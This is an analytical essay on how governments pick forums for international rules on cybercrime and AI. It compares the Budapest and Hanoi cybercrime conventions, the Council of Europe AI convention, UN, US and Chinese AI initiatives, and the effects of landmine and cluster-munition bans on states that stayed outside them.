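Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have so far stayed in the forum where it has been delayed, but in a dispute over cybercrime, Russia took the subject to a different forum. The Council of Europe, a regional organization, wrote a cybercrime treaty in 2001 and opened it to countries in other regions. Russia refused to join and eventually persuaded the UN General Assembly to negotiate a different treaty, which 96 countries have now signed. The Council of Europe has since written the first binding international treaty on AI, in much the same way as it wrote its cybercrime treaty.

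### How a regional body writes a treaty for outsiders

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization in Strasbourg with 46 member states. All 27 countries of the European Union (EU) belong to it, but the two organizations are separate. The Council's Committee of Ministers, where every member government has a seat, adopts its treaties. The Council can let countries from other regions help draft a treaty, sign it, or join it later.

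The Council of Europe drafted the Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention after the city where it opened for signature in November 2001. Four non-members, the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, took part in the drafting, which lasted four years, and signed on the first day. Only Council members could vote on adopting the text. The convention needed five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, and took effect in 2004. It requires its parties to outlaw offenses such as hacking and computer fraud, to give their police the power to secure electronic evidence, and to help one another obtain it.

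Any other country can join only if all the existing parties agree to invite it. This lets the parties keep out governments they do not trust with requests for evidence, but an invited country has to accept a text it did not help to write. Once it joins, it gets a seat on the committee that oversees the convention and drafts its protocols. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026) counts 82 parties, including Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines. *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) counts 83.

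Russia belonged to the Council until 2022 and helped draft the convention, but according to Meduza it was the only member that never signed. It objected to Article 32 as a threat to its sovereignty. The article lets investigators obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if the data are public or if someone with the legal authority to disclose them agrees.

Alexander Seger, who used to run the secretariat of the convention's committee, rejects that reading in the American law and security journal Just Security. He notes that ministers from the G8, which then included Russia, had agreed on the same rule in Moscow in 1999. He thinks Russia's real aim was a treaty that would let governments control the information their citizens see. Seger has an interest in defending the convention, but Russia's later drafts support his view. They would have outlawed "extremist"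 activity, incitement to subversion, and the use of digital data to mislead people.

### Russia's route through the General Assembly

Russia lobbied for a UN cybercrime treaty at a crime congress in Brazil in 2010. Western governments resisted, and the compromise was an expert group that met seven times between 2011 and 2021 without agreeing that a treaty was needed. While the group was still meeting, Russia sent the General Assembly a complete draft treaty in 2017 and proposed a resolution in December 2019 to set up a negotiating committee. The resolution had seventeen co-sponsors, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to The Cipher Brief, an American security publication.

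The Assembly passed the resolution by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that more countries voted against it or abstained than voted for it. Russia still won because abstentions do not count, but it could not have won in the expert group.

The governments that had voted against the talks then took part in them. In May 2021 the Assembly decided that the committee could settle substantive matters by a two-thirds majority if it failed to reach consensus. This rule favored Russia's opponents, because the 60 states that had voted against the resolution had cast 43 percent of the votes, enough to block any clause they all opposed.

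The committee negotiating the UN cybercrime convention opened its first session in New York in February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Over the next two and a half years, the committee rejected most of Russia's proposals. Iran, with Russia's support, called for votes to remove the human rights safeguards and lost. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on December 24, 2024. Pavlova and colleagues, who want democracies to resist Russia's plans for the internet, think the delegates settled their last differences more from fatigue than from agreement. Small countries had struggled to staff both these talks and separate UN talks on cybersecurity.

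### The two conventions compared

The UN treaty, often called the Hanoi Convention, opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. According to the United Nations, 71 states and the EU signed it at the ceremony. The depositary's list, the United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, had 79 signatories in July 2026, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports 96 in early December. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, says states can sign only until December 31, which may explain some of the late increase.

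| | Budapest Convention | Hanoi Convention |
|---|---|---|
| **Negotiated in** | Council of Europe, with four non-members | Committee of the General Assembly, open to all |
| **Adopted** | 2001 | 2024 |
| **Ratifications needed** | 5, including 3 Council members | Any 40 |
| **In force** | Since 2004 | Not yet |
| **Membership in late 2026** | 82 or 83 countries | 96 signatories, 3 ratifications |
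| **How others join** | By invitation, if all parties agree | Any state may join |
| **Notable absences** | China, Russia | United States |

The Hanoi and Budapest Conventions share much of their wording. Seger writes that the core of the Hanoi Convention, including its offenses, investigative powers and rules on cooperation, comes from the Budapest Convention. According to a paper on the website of the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh, the newer treaty reproduces or improves the older one's main norms. Under both, a government may refuse to hand over data if it believes the request is a form of political persecution. Both also require parties to protect human rights when they use the new police powers, and the Hanoi Convention adds that nothing in it permits the suppression of free expression and other basic freedoms.

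Critics think these safeguards are too weak. *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, argues that governments can use the Hanoi Convention to request personal data about any "serious" crime, meaning one that carries at least four years in prison. Many countries have speech crimes with sentences that long, and others could lengthen theirs to qualify. A government can also ask that the suspect not be told about the request.

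Both the Budapest and Hanoi Conventions allow secrecy, but the Budapest Convention covers electronic evidence of any crime, without the Hanoi Convention's four-year minimum. The conventions differ more in who can make requests. Iran, North Korea and Russia have signed the Hanoi Convention, and none of them could expect an invitation to join the Budapest Convention. The Hanoi safeguards therefore depend more on officials in each country recognizing and refusing abusive requests.

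Parties to the Hanoi Convention can also opt out of more than parties to the Budapest Convention, which allows only the reservations it lists. Of the three states that have ratified the Hanoi Convention, Qatar does not accept its articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children, and the sharing of intimate images without consent, because it considers them contrary to Islamic law. Vietnam says it will carry out the treaty on the basis of separate cooperation agreements and reciprocity. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* reproduces both statements.

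All three states, including Azerbaijan, also rejected the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over disputes about the treaty. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* suggests that other states might use the clause granting this jurisdiction to bring Russia before the Court over its cyber operations. Russia could prevent this by rejecting the Court's jurisdiction too. Meduza reports that Russia intends to ratify with reservations, though it has not yet said what they will be.

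The American absence may do more to limit the Hanoi Convention than any of these reservations. The State Department told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the United States "continues to review the treaty", and in 2026 its delegation only observed the committee's meetings. Pavlova and colleagues point out that companies in the United States and a few allied countries hold most of the electronic evidence police need. If those countries stay out, the treaty gives its parties no new way to obtain that evidence. Many developing countries had supported the treaty because they expected money, training and better access to evidence. The United States has cut its funding for some training programs.

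### The next round of talks

Russia dropped its demand for a longer list of offenses in exchange for the General Assembly's promise of negotiations on a protocol that could add more crimes. The negotiations will start in Vienna in January 2027, a Russian foreign ministry official told RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency.

*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes proposals from China and Russia. China wants governments to outlaw deliberately spreading false information with AI. Its proposal would also make companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, extremism, public disorder and offenses involving historical content, and would give police wider surveillance powers.

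The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence that existing law leaves a gap before anyone adds new crimes. Anjum and Abdalla similarly argue that the convention's technology-neutral wording already covers someone who commits fraud or hacks a network with an AI system. The proposals would mainly punish people who misuse AI and would not require its developers to make it safer.

Russia's opponents also have time, because the parties can adopt a protocol only once there are 60 of them, and the treaty so far has three. The negotiators have not yet settled the rules for the parties' meetings. In January 2026 they could not agree on how far campaign groups and other outsiders may take part, the same kind of dispute that stalled the CCW's review conference in November.

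### Why governments change forums

Scholars use different terms for moves like Russia's. In forum shopping, a government picks the available body most likely to give it the result it wants. In a 2007 study of trade disputes, the political scientist Marc Busch found that a country able to bring a complaint to either a regional panel or the World Trade Organization considers how far the precedent will reach as well as where it can win. A victory in the larger body helps against more countries, but a defeat there does more harm.

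Russia took the larger risk by seeking global rules on cybercrime. The resulting UN treaty, which the General Assembly approved, uses the Budapest Convention's definitions.

In 2004, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer described how developing countries used regime shifting after a 1994 trade agreement strengthened patents and copyrights worldwide. They took the subject to UN bodies on health, biodiversity, agriculture and human rights, where they could develop rules and arguments that favored them and then use these to press for changes in the trade system. Many of the developing countries that supported Russia's resolution had a similar grievance, since the Budapest Convention had been written without them. But the new forum did not produce a rival set of rules, because the states that preferred Budapest's rules also took part and had enough votes to defend them.

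In 2014 Julia Morse and Robert Keohane proposed the broader term "contested multilateralism" for cases where governments dissatisfied with one international institution challenge its rules through another, either by shifting to an existing body or by creating a competitor. Russia did both by using the General Assembly to create a treaty with its own conference of parties. Yet the competition seems to have helped the older treaty, the Budapest Convention. Seger reports that more countries joined it after the UN talks began. Pavlova and colleagues report the same and explain that joining no longer looked like a vote against a UN treaty. Both accounts come from supporters of the convention, and worsening cybercrime may also have persuaded some governments to join.

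Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in 2007 that powerful states benefit when international law is divided among many separate bodies. Weaker states then find it harder to form lasting coalitions or trade support on one subject for support on another, and a powerful state can move to a new forum if the old one becomes too responsive to weaker states. The Budapest states' conduct fits this argument in one respect. In 2022, as the UN talks were starting, they opened a second protocol to the Budapest Convention for signature, with faster ways to obtain evidence across borders. The Hanoi Convention does not include these, so only countries that the existing Budapest parties accept can use them.

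The argument explains Russia and China less well. Both are powerful, but they wanted to move cybercrime into a forum where every state has one vote, because they expected to win votes there. Much of the dispute about where to negotiate arises because a state can be strong in one forum and weak in another.

AI governance is already divided among many bodies. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes many initiatives in which only a few states take part actively and continuously. Most of what these initiatives have produced is not legally binding. If Benvenisti and Downs are right, this division suits the United States and China, since each can choose the body that imposes the fewest obligations on it. The most important binding text so far came from the Council of Europe.

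### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

In 2022 the Council of Europe began work on a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states, which Data Phoenix, an AI news site, lists as Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text in May 2024, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, and it opened for signature in Vilnius that September.

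The 11 outside states had no vote on adoption, but they, and especially the United States, had influence over the text because the members wanted them to sign. The main dispute was whether the convention should cover private companies. The United States and some others wanted it to cover governments' own use of AI and let each state decide whether to apply it to companies. The European Commission wanted companies covered as well.

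Under the compromise, every party must apply the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also "address risks and impacts" from all other private activity in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can do this by applying the convention's own obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen.

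The first declarations show how much choice this gives the parties. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, the detailed law it passed in 2024. Ukraine has chosen other measures without saying what they are. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces all three declarations.

Security was the other difficult subject. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still respect international human rights law. The convention does not cover national defense. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy.

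A country can join the convention without passing anything like the AI Act. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, therefore exaggerated when, according to Eunews, she greeted the first signatures by saying that the AI Act "goes global". The convention's flexible wording may have been needed to get the United States, Britain and Japan to sign, but it also makes their signatures a poor guide to how they will regulate companies.

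By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed. Five of the states are outside the Council of Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU has ratified, on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. No EU country has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU Council members that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The AI convention had been open for signature for 27 months by December 2026, which is not an unusual delay, since the Budapest Convention had the same rule and took 31 months to enter into force.

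China took no part in the drafting. The convention is open for signature only to Council members, the EU and the states that helped write it. Once it is in force, the Committee of Ministers can invite others, but only if all the parties agree. China therefore cannot join now, and it has promoted its own AI organization instead. The Council's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, spoke of a treaty with "a potentially global reach" in a statement published by Irish Tech News. Global reach would require European governments to invite China and China to accept rules on democracy that it had no part in writing.

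### What the convention asks of frontier developers

The convention places no direct obligations on companies. Each party must have a system for assessing and reducing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people harmed by AI a way to seek redress. Users should be able to tell when content comes from an AI system. Parties must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but each government decides for itself. A conference of the parties will review their reports, but it cannot inspect companies or punish states.

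The convention does not cover much of what governments would want to control in frontier AI. It does not limit a model's computing power or capabilities, require a license to train one, or require international notice of a serious accident. The research exclusion covers most of the training period, and the wording leaves it unclear whether a model that a company uses only internally counts as available for use. The defense exclusion covers military systems, whoever builds them.

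In the EU, the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The convention adds little to these requirements, and an American company that sells its models in the EU has to comply with the Act whether or not the United States ratifies the convention. By signing, the United States took on only the interim duty not to defeat the convention's purpose. If the Senate approved it, the government could satisfy the clause on private companies with "other appropriate measures" instead of passing a law like the AI Act. The convention affects Chinese developers only where they sell into countries that apply it to companies.

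## Where the United States and China want AI discussed

The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention under President Biden but has not ratified it, and China cannot join it yet. Each government has since focused on forums that suit it better. The United States rejects any global authority over AI and prefers groups of allied economies and direct talks with China. China says the United Nations should be the main channel, but in July 2026 it founded its own AI organization in Shanghai, outside the UN system. In September the two governments agreed to hold bilateral talks on AI.

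### What the UN has set up

The General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, argues that the UN's work on civilian AI cannot lead to binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate it.

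The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Their first report, in July 2026, found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. It also found that methods for controlling AI agents are falling behind what the agents can do. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, the co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence.

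The dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. All 193 UN members could take part, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Governments and other groups sent in more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack computers, data and trained people) first. Most other groups put safety first. Many governments therefore came to Geneva wanting access to AI more than limits on it, and both the United States and China have tried to appeal to that wish.

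*Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, concludes that the dialogue cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. It argues that technical work among the other countries, such as developing shared definitions, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reporting, is likely to achieve more. That work could continue while the two powers disagree, but it would not restrict American and Chinese companies at home.

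### The American case against global governance

Telegraph India reported that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told an AI summit in India in February 2026 that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He also said that adoption of the technology could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucratic oversight and centralized control. In June, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told a meeting of allies that they must "dispel the myth" of global governance developing in the UN or in the new Chinese organization, according to *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS.

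President Trump took the same position at the General Assembly on September 22. He dismissed warnings that AI could kill everyone, said that whoever won the AI race would win overall, and asked other countries to call the technology "superintelligence", or SI, because "artificial" made it sound fake. The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", as Anews reported. He proposed that each country's legislature make its own rules instead. According to the news site MeriTalk, he also said that Washington was already working with the leading laboratories to test new models.

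Elected legislatures would be more accountable than a UN agency for the rules they make, and governments can usually enforce their own laws. But national rules protect other countries only if the countries where companies build frontier AI adopt them. In an executive order signed on June 2, Trump asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to some models before release. The order expressly rules out any mandatory license or prior approval.

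The United States has taken part in the UN's work on AI, although it boycotted the talks on banning nuclear weapons. It sent a senior adviser, Katie Strickland, to the Geneva dialogue, where she spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this as taking part "at the working level". More than 60 ministers attended the meeting.

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration has put more effort into Pax Silica, a group it started in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths. Members sign a non-binding declaration. Ten more, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU, joined around the group's second summit, in Washington in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favor of AI policies that promote growth.

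Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who presented the statement, urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. The group's practical work concerns trade. The State Department is offering grants of $1 million to $50 million. A pilot project with Panama's ports and customs service is meant to speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals from trusted suppliers.

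Pax Silica therefore covers who can get the equipment for building AI, but barely addresses what its members may build with it. The group's control over supplies would help it enforce limits on frontier AI, since companies need great numbers of advanced chips to train the largest models, but nothing in its declared purposes suggests that it plans to.

### The organization in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping took up the idea at a summit of Pacific economies later that year. On July 16, 2026, ten days after the Geneva dialogue opened, 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António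 Guterres attended the signing.

Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets four purposes:

- to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all;
- to expand cooperation and create an open, fair and "non-discriminatory" environment for developing AI;
- to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it;
- to address the risks of AI together and promote safe and trustworthy systems.

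Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI. The organization is meant to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, align national strategies and technical standards, support open-source models, and promote global governance that converges with the UN's work.

The agreement imposes few obligations on its members. They must pay annual contributions on a scale that draws on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency. A state can leave with a year's notice, but it still owes any unpaid contributions. Members settle disputes through consultations, with no compulsory arbitration, according to a column in Kommersant by Anna Sytnik, who belongs to a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of large emerging economies. Neither she nor Magliveras mentions any duty to test AI systems, limit them or report accidents. Magliveras thinks the organization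 could later adopt binding principles without a new treaty.

China founded the organization, but like every other member it has one vote in the Council and could be outvoted. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must be present. If all 38 states that had signed by November joined, 26 would be enough for a meeting, and 18 of those could pass a decision against the other eight.

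China's influence over the organization is more likely to come from other sources. The headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the depositary of the agreement. Sytnik points out that the agreement does not provide for a permanent body of independent scientists, a limit on how much of the budget one donor can provide, or a public register of donations. She wants Russia, one of the first signatories, to benefit from the organization, so she has little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

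Chinese President Xi Jinping has also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, AI application centers that China would run with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to the Chinese business publication Caixin Global.

### Who has joined

Eight more states signed in the weeks after the ceremony. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). In November, China's foreign ministry put the number at 38. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion piece in Singapore's Business Times, notes that no G7 or EU country had joined,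 but warns Western readers against dismissing the organization as theater.

China has not persuaded all of its usual partners either. Seven of the 11 BRICS members have signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. The BRICS declaration adopted in Delhi on September 12 welcomed China's annual AI conference in Shanghai but did not mention the organization founded there the day before the conference opened. Sytnik thinks India may join only if members turn out to have a real say in decisions, since India also wants to speak for developing countries.

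Kazakhstan joined both the American group Pax Silica and the Chinese organization WAICO this summer. Neither its WAICO membership nor the Shanghai agreement prevents it from belonging to both, but Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted but not issued a warning that states joining the Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica. If the United States carries out this warning, countries that have so far benefited from both sides will have to choose between them.

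The agreement takes effect once any three states ratify it. China's legislature approved it on November 6, and three days later the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so, the business news outlet Yicai reported. Russia's government had accepted it by November 18, according to Vesti, a Russian state broadcaster. Klerk, a Russian business news site, reports that the agreement takes effect on November 26, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two. It is therefore unclear whether a third state has ratified it.

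WAICO's members have begun to meet anyway. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a gathering in Beijing as the organization's first summit. Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics, and one of them condemned the American and Israeli use of AI in the war against his country, although the agreement covers only civilian AI.

### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

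Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026 and agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

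Neither text defines an incident. According to an Axios report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Under the Chernobyl conventions, a state must report an accident whose radiation may reach another country. The AI channel has no public rule of that kind, so each government can decide whether to warn the other.

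Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

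Later that month, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement.

Only one side has described this understanding, in a television interview, which is weak evidence of what either side has accepted. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switched the system on. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The principle resembles the language on human control and judgment that both countries had accepted in September in the expert group's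 report on autonomous weapons, so it probably wasn't a large concession for either.

Earlier US–China hotlines give some reason to doubt that an AI channel would be reliable. Beijing suspended one in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to restore it in November 2023, but contact through it remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a Ukrainian summary of the South China Morning Post's reporting. An AI channel could likewise be suspended when relations are at their worst, which is when a misread incident would be most dangerous. In early November, officials from the two defense ministries met in Washington to work on a separate crisis communication agreement.

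### Power, votes and the fear of limits

Relative power explains much of the American preference. The United States has three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so it has more to lose than any other country from rules that 193 states write together. It also needs few partners, because it can deal directly with its only close rival and organize its suppliers through Pax Silica. But the American lead does not explain why Washington's policy changed, since the United States also led in AI under Biden, when it signed the Council of Europe's convention. The Trump administration's hostility to regulation at home and abroad seems to explain the change.

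Vote counts also matter. In October 2026, the United States was one of only five states to vote against negotiations on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee. China is better placed in UN bodies because it shares many developing countries' complaint that a few rich states control AI. In Shanghai, Xi warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, which the Business Times took as a rebuke of American policy.

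China may have had two reasons to want a new organization even if it can expect sympathy at the UN. The first, according to Sytnik, is that the UN can offer 193 states a place to agree on principles but does not supply chips, cloud computing or rights to use models. The cybercrime talks suggest the second, since Western governments took part in them and defeated most of Russia's proposals. No G7 government sits in the Shanghai organization, so China can promote its technical standards there without that opposition. Countries that come for training and equipment may also adopt the standards that come with them.

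Both governments also seem to fear being constrained, although only the American one says so. China's support for the UN has committed it to little so far, because neither the panel nor the dialogue can bind any state. Its reported work in UN settings is mostly about access and technical cooperation. It has joined a UN network on building AI capacity, and in the week of the Geneva dialogue a Chinese research institute used a separate UN summit there to launch a project for pooling model-testing methods. China abstained rather than voting no when the First Committee called for negotiations on autonomous weapons, and no one has yet asked it to vote on binding limits for frontier AI.

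### Where words and acts part

The United States can exchange test methods and warnings with China without contradicting Kratsios's speech. Such exchanges are international governance in the ordinary sense, but they do not create the authority above either government that he objected to. The draft warning on Pax Silica is harder to reconcile with the speech, because he told other countries to regulate for their own people while his government was preparing to penalize those that chose a Chinese partnership alongside the American one.

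China says that the Shanghai organization supports the UN, and the agreement and Guterres's presence at the signing are some evidence for this. States have also founded useful bodies outside the UN and linked them to it later. But on the safety questions that matter most for frontier AI, such as testing before release and warnings of accidents, China has agreed to talks with the United States that include no other governments. Sytnik asks whether the organization could become a bargaining point in China's dealings with Washington.

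The General Assembly has authorized only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. China could support renewal without giving anything up, and doing so would fit its statements about the UN. The United States could oppose renewal as a step toward global governance, or again send a few officials and reserve serious discussion for its talks with Beijing.

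## What ban treaties changed in states that refused to join

The campaigns to ban landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons expected most of the large military powers to stay out of the treaties. They hoped to restrain those powers anyway through stigma, the damage to a state's reputation from using or holding a weapon that many states have banned. Stigma seems to have worked to some extent for landmines and less for cluster munitions. There is little sign that it has affected nuclear arsenals.

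Stigma works only if someone imposes consequences. Campaigners can publicize the victims, allied governments can protest or refuse to help, and manufacturers can stop making a product that embarrasses them. Parties to the cluster munitions ban have taken on some of this work. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) issued a draft text for their September 2026 review conference that would commit them to "discourage, in every possible way" the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the weapons by non-parties.

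### What non-parties still do

The fullest figures come from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the research project of the two campaigns for the bans. Its staff want the treaties to succeed, but they also publish findings that embarrass their own side, such as mine use by states that joined. They work mainly from published material and do not report from war zones, so they probably miss some uses of the weapons.

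The table gives the latest findings. Those on mines come from The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) and Human Rights Watch. Those on cluster munitions come mainly from Humanity & Inclusion and DanChurchAid (2026), a Danish aid organization that clears mines.

| | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| **Parties** | 162 | 112 |
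| **Recent use by non-parties** | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia; possibly the United States | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| **Recent use by parties** | Ukraine | None confirmed |
| **Non-party producers** | 15, of which five seem active | 18, including states that only reserve the right; recent evidence for seven |
| **Recent transfers by non-parties** | United States to Ukraine | United States to Ukraine; North Korea to Russia |

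About 35 states are outside the mine ban, and most of them have not laid mines recently. But most were not at war, which weakens this as evidence of restraint. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since *Landmine Monitor* began reporting in 1999. Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since 2022, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025).

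Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, so two non-parties account for just over half the total. The main cause in Syria was civilians returning to land where earlier fighting had left explosives, and no change in present conduct could have prevented those casualties.

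Production of antipersonnel mines fell sharply after the 1990s. More than 50 states once made them, and as many as 40 have stopped. But 36 of those joined the treaty, which bans production. Only Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped while remaining outside it. Singapore, also outside the treaty, has moved partway toward it. Its only known manufacturer stopped making mines by 2015, and it votes for the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the treaty, but it will not promise never to produce mines again. The Monitor listed 12 producers outside the treaty in 2025 and 15 a year later.

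Supporters of the mine ban have found their best evidence in the arms trade. On November 20, 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) cited a "virtual end to transfers" of antipersonnel mines as a sign of the treaty's effect. The United States announced the same day that it would send such mines to Ukraine. Iran has also advertised mines for export.

Parties to the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) reports that parties to the cluster munitions ban have destroyed all their stocks. Non-parties have no duty to declare their stocks, so nobody can make a comparable count for them. Laos, which has not joined the mine ban, said in 2024 that it would report voluntarily.

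Thailand's conduct suggests that a government's own promise matters more than the general stigma against a weapon. Thailand has joined the mine ban but not the cluster munitions ban. In 2025 it accused Cambodia, also a party to the mine ban, of laying new mines along their border, and used the treaty's procedure to demand an explanation. Cambodia denied the charge. Thailand used cluster munitions during border fighting that year.

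### American policy since 1992

The United States is a good place to look for stigma against the banned weapons because it has a free press and an active campaign movement, and many of its allies have joined both treaties. It also owns the weapons and has fought several wars since the bans. Its policy has changed under every president since Bill Clinton.

| President | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions |
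|---|---|---|
| **Clinton** | 1998: plans to join by 2006 if the military finds alternatives | 2001: wants new models to fail less than 1 percent of the time |
| **George W. Bush** | 2004: drops the plan to join, but will give up mines that stay live indefinitely | 2008: sets a 2018 deadline to stop using models that fail more than 1 percent of the time |
| **Obama** | 2014: ends production and limits use to Korea | 2016: suspends sales to Saudi Arabia |
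| **Trump, first term** | 2020: lifts Obama's limits | 2017: drops the 2018 deadline |
| **Biden** | 2022: restores the limits; 2024: sends mines to Ukraine | 2023: starts sending them to Ukraine |
| **Trump, second term** | 2025: reverses the limits again | 2025: Israel signs a contract to supply new ones |

For about 25 years, this record gave the campaigns some reason for confidence. American forces have not used antipersonnel mines on a large scale since the 1991 Gulf War. George W. Bush rejected the mine ban but accepted part of its reasoning when he gave up the mines that stay live longest. His administration announced its cluster munitions policy weeks after the Dublin conference adopted the ban on these weapons, and justified the policy by the harm unexploded submunitions do to civilians.

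The United States had not joined the ban on cluster munitions when Textron, the last American maker, announced in 2016 that it was ending production. Textron stopped partly because the weapons had become controversial. It told investors that the political climate had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales.

The war in Ukraine then created demand for both weapons. In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send cluster munitions because Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery shells. He had to override a restriction on exporting models with high failure rates. Britain, Canada and Spain, all parties to the ban, publicly opposed the use of the weapons but did not reduce their cooperation with Washington.

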